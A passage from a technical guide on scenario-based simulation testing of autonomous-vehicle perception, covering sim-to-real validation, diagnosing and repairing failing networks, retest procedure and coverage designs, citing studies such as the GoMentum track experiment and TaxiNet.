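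An active search gains nothing where the satisfaction value is flat. Early in a search, the tester should plot the value against each parameter. If nearly all the runs have the same value, the sampler has no direction to follow and needs a graded margin like the one in the stop-sign example. If the value is flat only where the car could not stop even with perfect perception, the tester can remove those settings and use the remaining runs on ones where the network affects the outcome.

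## Checking simulated failures against reality

A simulated failure that recurs in ten reruns, with images that look right, shows reliably how the car behaves in the simulator, but the car may behave differently on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two errors that the sim-to-real gap can cause. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in the corresponding real situation, and it wastes engineers' time. In the Munich street test, for example, a steering network failed in plain CARLA but not on the street. False confidence occurs when the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, which can let a dangerous fault through.

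Rerunning counterexamples in the real world can expose false alarms but not false confidence, where a setting passes in simulation and fails in reality. Those settings aren't in the error table, which contains only simulated failures. To find them, a tester has to also check a sample of the passes, or start from real failures and see whether the simulator reproduces them.

### Seven settings on a test track

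Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did both kinds of rerun at GoMentum Station, a proving ground in California. They drove around part of the site to collect lidar and camera data, used the data to build a 3D copy in the LGSVL simulator, and tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. That version dates from January 2019, so the results are for an old system.

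The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into its path, hesitated and walked on. The Scenic program sampled three values: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance covered before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

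VerifAI ran 1,294 tests in simulation, and 2% of them were unsafe. The researchers plotted the results and chose seven settings to test on the track: two unsafe, three marginal (safe, but close to unsafe settings) and two safe with only safe settings nearby. On the track, a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. The equipment could not start the dummy after a set delay, so an operator started it by hand when a countdown ended.

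| Setting | Closest approach in simulation | Closest approach on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
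| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs at settings that were unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 86%). Of the 15 runs at marginal and safe settings, 14 were safe (93%, with an interval of about 70% to 99%). Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the runs are independent, and the eight runs at unsafe settings cover only two settings. The evidence looks weaker still if we count settings instead of runs. Three of the seven settings produced an unsafe track run, and both settings that were unsafe in simulation would fall among those three by chance about one time in seven.

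Neither unsafe setting was a false alarm, since each produced at least two unsafe runs. But three of the eight runs were safe, so a tester who ran a setting only once could easily have mistaken it for a false alarm. A setting that fails half the time on the track has a 6% chance of passing four runs in a row. A tester should therefore repeat a counterexample several times on the track before dismissing it.

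The experiment also found one case in which simulation made a setting look safer than it was. In one run of the third marginal setting, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The satisfaction value alone did not identify this setting as risky, because its simulated clearance was larger than that of the first safe setting. The researchers had chosen it because neighbouring settings failed. This is only one run, but it suggests choosing which passes to recheck by the results of neighbouring settings as well as by their own satisfaction values.

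False confidence may matter more than the 14 safe runs suggest, because far more settings passed in simulation than failed. About 26 of the simulated tests were unsafe, and if five in eight of those would also fail on the track, that makes 16 real failures. About 1,268 tests were safe, and if only 2% of those would fail on the track, that adds another 25. The experiment cannot exclude a rate of 2% or even much higher. The two settings with safe neighbours were run five times in total without a violation, which at 95% confidence shows only that their failure rate is below 45%.

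The researchers replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs and judged that one was probably caused by a perception failure, one by a prediction failure and four by planning failures. In the only collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the prediction failure, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the planning failures it alternated between yielding and going first. The collision and the other unsafe run of the same setting had different causes. A setting can therefore fail both in simulation and on the track even if the simulator did not reproduce the fault that occurred on the track.

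The experiment is weak evidence about perception. The scenario program varied only the pedestrian's timing, Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, and one violation in six came from perception. The results don't show whether simulated fog affects a camera network the way real fog does.

### Measuring the gap between two runs

A track run can differ from its simulation because the simulator is wrong or because the testers did not reproduce the setting exactly. To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues took the four runs with accurate position data and simulated each one five more times, using the parameter values that occurred on the track.

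They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch between two paths in position or time. If two paths differ by 1 metre at one point, or one lags the other by 1 second throughout, the distance is 1. The real and simulated paths were 5.1 to 10.9 apart, while simulations of the same run were 1.1 to 3.7 apart from each other. Dynamic time warping, which averages the mismatch over the whole path, gave distances of 0.9 to 1.4 between real and simulated paths and 0.2 to 0.4 between simulations.

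If the worst-case measure had a small enough bound, a guarantee shown in simulation would also hold in reality. For example, if the car's distance from the pedestrian over time always stayed within 0.5 of its simulated course, a simulated clearance of 3 metres would guarantee a real one of at least 2.5 metres. With mismatches of 5 or more, no such guarantee is possible, and the researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough.

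Some of the mismatch had visible causes. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Apollo also would not start from the real car's exact position, so the researchers had to shift the starting position. The variation among the simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator, since the simulator is deterministic.

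The track test took about eight people half a day to set up and another half day to run, with each run lasting 10 to 15 minutes. That is roughly 64 person-hours for 23 runs, or nearly three per run, so testers need other checks to decide which settings to try on the track.

### Finding the same situation in recorded drives

Existing real-world recordings may include the situation in which the perception network failed in simulation. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that looks for such recordings. It takes a Scenic program and a set of labelled frames, and returns the frames that the program could have produced. The tester can then run the network on those frames and see whether it fails there too.

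The algorithm turns each line of the Scenic program into a mathematical constraint and uses a solver to check whether the label satisfies it. For a program that places a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the test car, it first checks that the test car's recorded position is on a road, then that its heading fits, then that another car is in the right place. If the program uses a random value that the label doesn't record, such as a spot on the kerb from which it places two cars, the solver checks whether any value would fit. A frame can match even if it contains additional objects.

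The researchers tested the algorithm on 700 street images from nuScenes and five scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at a junction. Three people sorted the images by hand, and the researchers kept the matches on which all three agreed. The algorithm found all 49 of these and another 20. Twelve of the 20 were correct matches that people had missed. The other eight were wrong because the labels wrongly placed a pedestrian in the junction who was on the pavement beside it. The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, while a person needed about an hour for all five, so it saves labour more than time.

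Some failures depend on how a scene develops, so checking them requires video rather than a single frame. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video. It converts each road user's behaviour into a state machine, with states such as "follow the lane" and "change lane", and checks whether the recorded behaviour matches a possible run of that machine for a minimum number of time steps. It judged 16 of 20 videos correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two vision-language models from 2024. Newer models would probably do better. The errors again came from the labels. A separate network predicted what each vehicle was doing, and in one video its prediction switched from a left turn to a right turn although the car only turned left. The search time grows steeply with the number of objects, and with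 eight objects it exceeded the 10-second limit.

Both studies tested how well the algorithm finds matches, but neither tested whether simulated failures recur in them. The algorithm compares only features that appear in both the program and the labels. The nuScenes labels give each object's position, heading and type, so a search for the stop sign failure would ignore the fog, the sun and the paint, and return approaches on clear days as matches for a failure in thick fog. The tester has to add the missing values, and can calculate the sun's height from the time and place of the recording and estimate the fog from weather records or the contrast of distant objects.

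The tester also needs to narrow the program to the region that failed, for example with `fog = Range(45, 60)` instead of the full range. Suppose the network took too long to detect the sign in nearly every simulated run in that region. If the tester finds ten matching recordings and the network detects the sign in time in all of them, the true failure rate is below 26% at 95% confidence, and much of the simulated failure was a false alarm. The ten recordings should come from different drives, because consecutive frames of one approach are not independent. If the search finds no matching recordings, that shows only that the collection contains no such situation, and it suggests what to record next.

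Recordings can reveal false confidence if the tester reverses the procedure. The tester can search for recordings that match settings the network passed in simulation and count its failures there. Alternatively, the tester can take recorded approaches in which the network detected a real sign too late, rebuild them in the simulator, and look for those in which the network detects the simulated sign in time. Both tests are open loop and cover only conditions that the recording cars met.

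### Scaled cars

A small physical car can crash without harming anyone, so testers can repeat closed-loop failures on it. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a digital copy of both. They tested three networks that steer from camera images, and disturbed the images while the car drove. They used 19 artificial corruptions, including fog, blur and changed brightness, at five levels of severity, and an adversarial pattern in several configurations. This made 642 one-lap runs, half in simulation.

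Each lap received a score from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track at the start and not returning. Of the 285 combinations of network and corruption, 165 (58%) had the same score in simulation and reality. The real car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car in 44 (15%), so for corruptions the simulator understated failures more often than it overstated them. With the adversarial pattern, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 configurations and the real car in none. This fits the earlier finding that attacks often lose strength in the physical world.

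The gap between simulated and real results also depended on the type of corruption. When the researchers changed the brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps cleanly, and the real car only 7. With artificial fog, frost, snow and rain, almost every lap failed in both environments. Testers should therefore be especially careful about trusting simulated passes under unusual light.

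The real car failed 25 of the 86 laps that the simulated car had completed cleanly. To choose which of these laps to repeat physically, the researchers measured how uncertain the network had been in simulation. They ran it many times on each image with some of its connections randomly switched off, and used the spread of the steering angles as the uncertainty. Repeating only the 42 laps with above-median uncertainty revealed 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports a loss of 5%, which is the four missed failures as a share of all 86 laps. They are 16% of the 25 failures.

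The study somewhat overstates the simulator's part in the gap, because the researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real images, and differences between the networks may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers also added fog by filtering the camera image in both environments, so the real car never drove through fog. A scaled car also differs from a full-size one in camera height, mass and tyre grip. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only one study that examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute, and they point out that testing on physical hardware does not by itself show that the results apply to a full-size car.

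### Whether the network uses the same evidence

The checks so far compare the network's outputs or the car's behaviour, but a network can give the same output to a real and a simulated image for different reasons. For example, it might recognise a CARLA stop sign by its clean red outline and a real one by its white letters. It would recognise both on a clear day, but fog that blurs the letters would then harm its performance more on the road than in the simulator.

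Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measure this difference with a quantity called decisive-feature fidelity. For an image x, a program looks for a slightly altered image x′ that changes the network's output by a set amount. It does so by minimising

(s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here s summarises the output in one number, such as the steering angle, and s* is the original value shifted by 0.1. The second term keeps the alteration small and the third, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, keeps it smooth. The size of the alteration at each pixel forms a map M of the parts of the image that the output depends on. The program averages this map over a grid of 16 × 16 cells, does the same for the simulated version of the scene, and computes

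DFF = (1/256) · Σₚ (M_real,p − M_sim,p)²

over the 256 cells p. Despite the name, a lower value means a closer match. Suppose that changing the network's output takes an alteration of 0.05 in four cells covering the sign in the real image, but in four cells of sky in the simulated one. Eight cells then differ by 0.05, and DFF is 8 · 0.0025 / 256, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵. If the alterations fell in the same cells in both images, it would be 0.

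The researchers first checked that the measure, DFF, detects a known difference. They retrained two copies of a steering network, one to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image and the other to keep using the road. They then set the patch to show the original network's own answer, so both copies agreed with the original equally well. DFF was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch, and its map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would.

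In the main test, ten image generators produced synthetic versions of 96 real street images from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives. Three perception models, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, processed both the real and synthetic images. If similar outputs went with similar evidence, the correlation between output agreement and DFF would be close to −1. The table shows the actual correlations and how closely DFF agreed with a version that finds the decisive pixels by a different method.

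| Perception model | Output agreement and DFF, main test | Output agreement and DFF, 60 pairs from other scenes | Agreement between the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Visual similarity was also a poor guide. A standard measure of it had a correlation with DFF of at most 0.22 in either direction. The exception was the drivable-area model in the other scenes, where a simpler similarity measure had a correlation of −0.41 with DFF.

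These results support checking more than appearance and outputs, but less strongly than they seem to. A noisy measure correlates weakly with everything, and for two of the three models the two methods of finding decisive pixels hardly agreed. The drivable-area model provides the best evidence, because its DFF values are more trustworthy and still correlated only weakly with output agreement. The synthetic images were also often poor copies. Even with the basic generator, agreement between the lane-line outputs averaged 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correlation between DFF and output agreement might be stronger with a better simulator.

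Safaei and colleagues recommend the measure for screening, with a person inspecting the pairs that have high values. A low value does not guarantee that a simulated result will hold on the road. Screening takes about a second per image and model on one graphics processor, but it requires real images with closely matched simulated versions.

An engineer cannot tell from a single number what to fix. A related paper, *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), averaged the map over each type of object instead of over a grid, using 2,126 pairs of KITTI images and their rendered copies. All three models gave buildings less weight in the copies than in the real images, and the steering and lane-line models also gave traffic signs less weight. In a test of sign detection, a loss of weight on the sign itself would suggest a problem with its texture or lettering in the simulator. However, the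 figures for signs are noisy because signs cover only a few cells, and none of the three models was a sign detector.

### Choosing what to make real

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap and found that 76% try to reduce it and 94% report some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 use more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor or perception output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only image similarity cannot show that a more realistic simulator gives more accurate test verdicts. The review covers peer-reviewed papers published in English since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports, so practice inside companies may differ.

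The review divides a test set-up into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the scenario (road and weather), the other road users, the sensing, the localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer that runs the driving software. A check is informative only if the component under suspicion is real. In on-road vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which 28 of the studies used, a real car drives while a simulator supplies some or all of its surroundings. If a tester used this method to add artificial fog to the camera images, the real braking and computing delays would make the stopping distance more credible, but the check would not catch a false alarm caused by unrealistic fog.

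| Check | Can reveal false alarms | Can reveal false confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Track runs of counterexamples | Yes, with several repeats | No |
| Track runs of simulated passes | No | Yes, but each run covers one setting |
| Recordings that match a counterexample | Yes, for perception | No |
| Recorded failures rebuilt in the simulator | No | Yes, for conditions already met on the road |
| Scaled car | As a first indication | As a first indication |
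| Network outputs on paired real and simulated frames | Yes, for perception | Yes, for perception |
| Decisive-feature fidelity | Flags doubtful pairs only | Flags doubtful pairs only |

The four stop sign parameters need different checks. Testers cannot schedule fog, so the practical check is to use recorded approaches in fog. They can easily reproduce the branch and the sign's paint on a track. Tests with a low sun need careful timing, because at middle latitudes the sun sinks by about 10 degrees in the last hour before sunset. Each run takes 10 to 15 minutes, so testers can do four to six runs in that hour on a clear evening.

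At GoMentum's pace, a day on the track allows about 25 runs. One reasonable split is to run two counterexamples from different groups four times each, three passes with failing neighbours four times each, and five of the remaining passes, drawn at random, once each. The Halton points from the search are a good source for these five. After each run, the tester should record the sun's height, how much of the sign the branch hid and the car's path, and rerun the simulation with those values. Otherwise a branch that moved in the wind could look like an error in the simulator.

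## Diagnosing failures, repairing the network and retesting

Once the tester knows which simulated failures are likely to occur on a real road, engineers have to repair the system. To do that, they need to know what the failures have in common and which part of the system caused them.

### Grouping the counterexamples

A clustering program needs a measure of how far apart two rows of the error table are. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) adds the number of categories in which two settings differ to the straight-line distance between their numerical parameters. The two worst settings in the cross-entropy example have fog at 57 and 52 and the sun at 6 and 3 degrees. Divided by the ranges (60 and 40), the differences are 0.083 and 0.075, so the settings are 0.11 apart if the paint is the same and 1.11 apart if it isn't. Settings with the same paint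 are at most 1.41 apart, so the program would sort the rows mainly by paint. A tester who doesn't want that can count a difference in paint as 0.3 instead of 1.

Looking only at counterexamples can lead testers to blame the wrong parameter. Suppose that 1,000 runs include 600 signs with new paint, 300 faded and 100 defaced, and that the car fails at 60, 45 and 45 of them, respectively. Signs with new paint account for the most failures, but the car fails at 10% of them, compared with 45% of defaced signs. Dreossi and colleagues found that a white car seen from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared in 13 of 500 counterexamples. They concluded that the network misses white cars driving away on forest roads, but did not compare the 13 in 500 with how often their generator produced such scenes.

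They also applied principal-component analysis, which finds the direction in which the rows are most spread out. The sideways position of the first car had the largest weight (0.74), followed by brightness and contrast, so they concluded that the network was sensitive to these. But a large weight means that failures occur across a wide range of that parameter, and the researchers note when introducing the method that this can mean the network fails whatever the value is.

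Plotting the satisfaction value of every run, including passes, against each parameter avoids both problems. Fremont and colleagues did this with their TaxiNet falsification runs. The aircraft performed poorly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway if it started 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and the crossing hid the painted lines.

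### Rules for when a detector fails

Plots of single parameters can miss failures that depend on a combination of them. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, extracted rules for such combinations automatically. They used *Grand Theft Auto V* to generate 950 images from each of four Scenic programs and recorded whether the car detector SqueezeDet handled each one correctly. They then found rules with two algorithms. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenes by the condition that best separates successes from failures. The anchors method starts from one scene and looks for a few conditions that make the same outcome very likely.

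The researchers checked each rule by adding it to its Scenic program and generating 500 new images. The table shows the rule with the highest failure rate for each program.

| Scene | Failure rate, original program | Failure rate, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car cutting across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| Car partly hidden behind another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, sun low ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% |
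| Car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The first rule requires the other car to be of one particular model, within 8.84 metres, and on one side of a certain line. The detector did worse on close cars, which is surprising because they look larger, and an engineer can act on this finding.

A rule can have a high failure rate but cover few of the failures. Some rules matched none of the actual failures in the test images. The fourth rule names three car models and three colour ranges, which fewer than one scene in 100,000 would satisfy if the program drew models and colours uniformly. It describes a real weakness but accounts for almost none of the original 10.4%. A tester should report both a rule's failure rate and how many of the known failures it covers, and prefer rules with few conditions. In the second scene, the game added pedestrians that the program had not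 requested and the researchers could not log. The detector often mistook them for cars, which probably explains the weaker rule.

### Changing one thing at a time

A rule shows which parameters are associated with failure, but the tester has to change them to find out whether they cause it. In the original Scenic case study, Fremont and colleagues started from an image in which SqueezeDet reported three cars where there was one. They kept most of the scene fixed, varied the rest, and generated 150 images for each variation. Precision is the share of reported cars that were really there.

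| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original image) | 33.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Small changes to position, angle and colour | 62.8% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |

If varying a feature restores the network's performance, its original value contributed to the failure. By this reasoning, the car's model and colour contributed most. But when the background varied too, precision was only 61.3%, so much of the improvement depended on the original background. Further variations showed that closeness to the camera and a shallow viewing angle also contributed. A parameter's effect near one failure may not hold elsewhere, so the tester should repeat the test around several failures from the same group.

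TaxiNet is a cleaner example. The network did badly on clear afternoons, and the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the camera image shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. They simulated cloudless days at different times, first normally and then with shadows switched off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Because nothing else in the scene changed, this is strong evidence that the shadows caused them. In the stop-sign example, the tester could similarly remove the branch's shadow from the sign but leave the branch in place.

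### Typical patterns in perception errors

When a search adds an error at every time step, as Warner and colleagues did with the truck planner, each counterexample is a long sequence of numbers, and the tester cannot easily plot the parameters one by one. The researchers took 300 collisions found by adaptive stress testing and arranged the errors as rows of a matrix D, with one column per time step. If μ is the average row, principal-component analysis finds a few basic shapes, the columns of a matrix V, and describes each sequence by how much of each shape it contains:

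D* = (D − μ)·V, and approximately D = D*·Vᵀ + μ

The second formula turns a short description back into a full sequence of errors. The researchers sorted the results into three groups with a standard clustering algorithm and converted each group back into a typical sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they ran these sequences in the simulator, the truck collided in every scenario they tried. The components were largest just before the collisions, so engineers can use them to find the moments to examine.

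The collisions show that the three sequences are sufficient to cause a failure, but not that every part of them is needed. For example, the pattern includes a needless rightward error that the search agent had learned to add. A tester can set one part of a sequence to zero and rerun it, and if the truck still crashes, that part was not needed. The first three components also explain only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road, so they miss much of how the failures differ. The researchers took the wider spread of these errors as a sign that they matter more than sideways ones, which is doubtful for the reason given above. The study did not examine the sim-to-real gap, so an engineer should check recordings to see whether the real detector ever makes errors of this shape.

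### Finding the part at fault

The tester can check perception first by rerunning the failure with the true positions of objects, as in the TaxiNet work. If the car still fails, the tester can check prediction by also giving the planner the true future paths of other road users. If the car fails even then, the fault lies in planning or control, or no system could have avoided the failure.

If a failed scene passes when the planner is given perfect perception, the planner may still be partly at fault. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph in fog does not detect a stop sign until it is 22 metres away, and overruns the line. The car stops in time when given the sign's true position, which suggests that perception caused the failure. But it needs only 14.5 metres to stop from 20 mph on a dry road, so a planner that slowed to that speed in fog would also have prevented the failure. Engineers can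 then choose which part to change.

*MoDitector* evaluates each module based on the input it received. If the planned path hits an object that perception had detected, the planner is at fault, and if the car strays from the planned path, the control module is at fault. *MoDitector* counts only errors shortly before the failure, since earlier ones matter less. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that failures often concentrate in planning, but also that small upstream errors surface later in the pipeline, where they are hard to trace.

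Language models can now do part of the diagnosis. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT, a tool for Apollo that lines up the recorded outputs of all modules in time, finds the interval in which the car violated the property, and has a language model propose and check explanations. In one real bug, Apollo would not overtake a nearly stationary car because the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the other car would get in the way, which made the planner look overcautious. HINT then searches the module's source code, and for 77.8% of real bugs it ranked the faulty code class among its top five candidates. The code search helps little when a trained network misses a sign, because that fault is in the network's weights, but finding the faulty module is still useful.

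### Retraining on the failures

If perception is at fault, the usual repair is to add images of the failing situation to the training data. This takes little work because the simulator supplies the labels. In the Scenic case study, Fremont and colleagues replaced 10% of a 4,000-image training set and tested each retrained network on 400 images from the original general scenarios. One measure was recall, the share of real cars that the network found.

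| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misclassified image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Any car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Copies of the failure made the network worse, and the broader of the two new scenarios helped more. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced 5% of a training set with images of overlapping cars. Precision on such images rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and was unchanged on the original kind of image. Both experiments are from 2019 and used synthetic images for training and testing.

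The TaxiNet results show that a repair can make a network worse. A new training set of the same size, drawn from the broad falsification program, raised the share of successful runs from 55% to 82%. A set with extra images from around the runway crossing reached 86%, but the aircraft then did worse on the rest of the runway than with the general set. The researchers also continued training the 82% network with 20% more images. Its success rate rose to 85% with general images but fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone.

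### Whether repairs hold on real images

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, searched simulated streets for scenes in which a segmentation network did badly, then used an image generator trained on Cityscapes to make the scenes look like photographs. They added up to 900 of these images to the 2,975 real ones in the training set. On real Cityscapes photographs, the median overlap between predicted and true car pixels rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Plain simulator images raised it to 0.86, and training for longer on the old data raised it to 0.84. Longer training may therefore explain about half the gain from plain simulator images, so every retraining experiment needs a control trained for longer on the old data.

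In *RoboTron-Sim* (2025), Xiao, Feng and colleagues added CARLA scenes of hard situations, such as night driving, rain and sudden cut-ins, to the training data of planners tested on real nuScenes recordings. This reduced the error of the planned path in hard scenes by only about 1% for an existing planner, but by about 12% for one based on a language model. The researchers then gave the language-model planner two more inputs, the camera's geometry and whether each image was simulated, and report a 48% lower path error and a 46% lower collision rate in hard scenes. This suggests that the network's design largely determines how much it learns from simulated images.

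Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, automated the whole cycle. A vision-language model sorts failures by cause, a world model generates similar videos, and the planner is retrained on them. They report that this corrected 62.5% of the failures on nuScenes. Because those failures came from the training recordings, the planned collision rate on separate validation recordings is stronger evidence. It fell from 0.31% to 0.19% for one planner, but only from 0.22% to 0.20% for another.

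These results make it plausible that repairs carry over to real images, especially if the training images look realistic. They don't show that a network repaired with simulated fog works in real fog. Attaoui and colleagues tested on ordinary street photographs, and the hard cases in *RoboTron-Sim* came from a list of categories instead of a search for the planner's failures. A tester who retrains the stop-sign network on CARLA fog still needs to test it on real recordings of signs in fog.

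### Why the old scenario no longer counts

Before retraining, the stop-sign program tested the network on conditions it had not been prepared for, so a pass was some evidence that it would cope with other unfamiliar conditions. After retraining on the program's failures, the network has been trained on the same street, 3D sign model and simulated fog that the program uses. It may have learned that a pale red patch at a certain height beside this street is a stop sign. New random draws from the program would still give a fair estimate of the failure rate within the program, but they would provide little evidence about performance on any other street.

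Reusing the same settings is worse, because the network may have memorised them. A less obvious problem is that comparing several retrained networks on one test and keeping the best can make that network look better than it is. If ten networks each fail in 5% of settings and the tester runs each on 100 settings, the lowest measured failure rate will typically be about 2%. Choosing a network this way makes the test part of the training procedure, even though no test image entered the training set.

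Testing on old counterexamples also exaggerates the improvement. Counterexamples are scenes the old network got wrong, so a network that makes different mistakes will do better on them even if it is no better overall. In the 2018 experiments of Dreossi and colleagues, ordinary cropping, flipping and blurring of training images raised precision on one set of counterexamples from 63% to 68%, with no counterexamples in the training data. Adding counterexamples from a Halton search raised it to 78%, so about a third of the gain did not depend on them.

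### A retest procedure

The tester should set aside test conditions before anyone looks for patterns in the failures, since a diagnosis also shapes the new training data. In the stop-sign example, suppose most failures have fog above 45 and the sun below 10 degrees. The tester could hold out the following, and exclude them from all training images:

| Held out | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Sun between 4 and 6 degrees | The repair works between the settings used for training |
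| Fog above 55 | The repair extends beyond them |
| One street, one model of sign and one kind of branch | The network did not just learn particular 3D models |

If the retrained network passes 59 independent random runs in a held-out region without a failure, its failure rate there is below 5% at 95% confidence. This holds only if the tester has not used the region to choose between networks.

Next, the tester runs the old and new networks on the same 300 random settings from the whole semantic space. Suppose the new network fixes 22 failures and introduces 7. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the new one is probably better overall. The tester should still group and diagnose the 7 new failures, because a cluster among them could mean that the repair made the network worse in some conditions, as happened with TaxiNet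 on the rest of the runway.

The tester should then search the new network for failures using a different method and a new random seed. Dreossi and colleagues retrained a network on counterexamples found by Halton sampling. Its precision rose from 63% to 78% on other Halton counterexamples and from 37% to 56% on counterexamples from a cross-entropy search. A retest with Halton sampling alone would have missed how poorly it still performed on the cross-entropy counterexamples. As in the first search, the tester should reserve some runs for the rest of the space.

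The effort needed to find new failures can also indicate how much retraining has helped. Over three rounds of retraining, Dreossi and colleagues needed about 6, 14 and 26 hours to collect counterexamples by uniform random sampling, and they stopped a fourth round after more than 50 hours. If each round collected about the same number of counterexamples, the failure rate fell roughly fourfold between the first and the third. This comparison is valid only if the search method, semantic space and computing power stay the same.

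The tester may also need to check a second property. A network trained on many images of faint signs in fog may start to detect signs where there are none, and testing only that "the car stops before the line" cannot reveal this. The tester should add foggy streets without a sign, some with red billboards or tail lights, and require the car to drive through without braking.

If the retest finds a serious failure and the engineers train on it, its held-out conditions become training data. The tester therefore needs a separate set of held-out conditions for each planned round of repair, including at least one street and one sign model that nobody uses until the last round.

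## Deciding when the search has covered enough

A search over scenes has no natural end, because the tester can always draw another setting. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*, and none reported an established method for judging when the tested scenarios are comprehensive or realistic enough. They relied on requirements set before testing, performance and coverage figures, mileage targets for each stage of a release, and engineering experience. Time and resources also limited how much they tested. Seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers, so the sample may not represent the industry. But Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, also list the rule for when to stop testing among the field's open questions.

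### Bins, pairs and triples

The simplest coverage measure divides each parameter's range into bins and gives the share of bins that at least one run has tried. If fog, sun and branch position have ten bins each, ten runs can fill every bin. Those runs would still test only 10 of the 1,000 combinations, and might never include thick fog with a low sun.

Testing every combination takes too long as the grid gets finer. At 30 seconds per run, the 972 tests in the NIST study's grid take about eight hours. With ten levels instead of three for each of the five weather parameters, and the same four levels of occlusion, the grid would have 10⁵ · 4 = 400,000 tests and take 139 days.

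An all-pairs design is a compromise. For any two parameters, it includes every combination of their levels at least once. The three-level grid needs at least 12 such tests, because one weather parameter and the occlusion have 12 combinations between them, and a standard design manages with 18. At ten levels the minimum is 100, and 121 tests are enough. To build them, the tester numbers the tests by two figures a and b, each from 0 to 10, and gives parameter k (from 1 to 6) the level

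(a + k·b) mod 11

which is the remainder after division by 11. For any two parameters, exactly one choice of a and b gives each pair of levels, so 11 · 11 tests cover all pairs. The tester replaces the unused eleventh level with any real one and shares the eleven numbers among the four degrees of occlusion. The tests take about an hour.

This design can miss failures that require three conditions at once. It combines the thickest fog with the lowest sun only once or twice, so a failure that also requires one particular degree of occlusion has roughly a one in four chance of appearing. Adding a third figure c and the term k²·c to the formula covers every combination of three parameter values in 1,331 tests, or 11 hours. Covering every combination of four the same way takes 14,641 tests, or five days.

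All these measures depend on how the tester divides each parameter into levels, a choice that Zhao and colleagues call arbitrary for continuous parameters. One passed test is also enough to mark a bin as covered, even if the car would fail in 30% of the settings inside it.

### Gaps between tested settings

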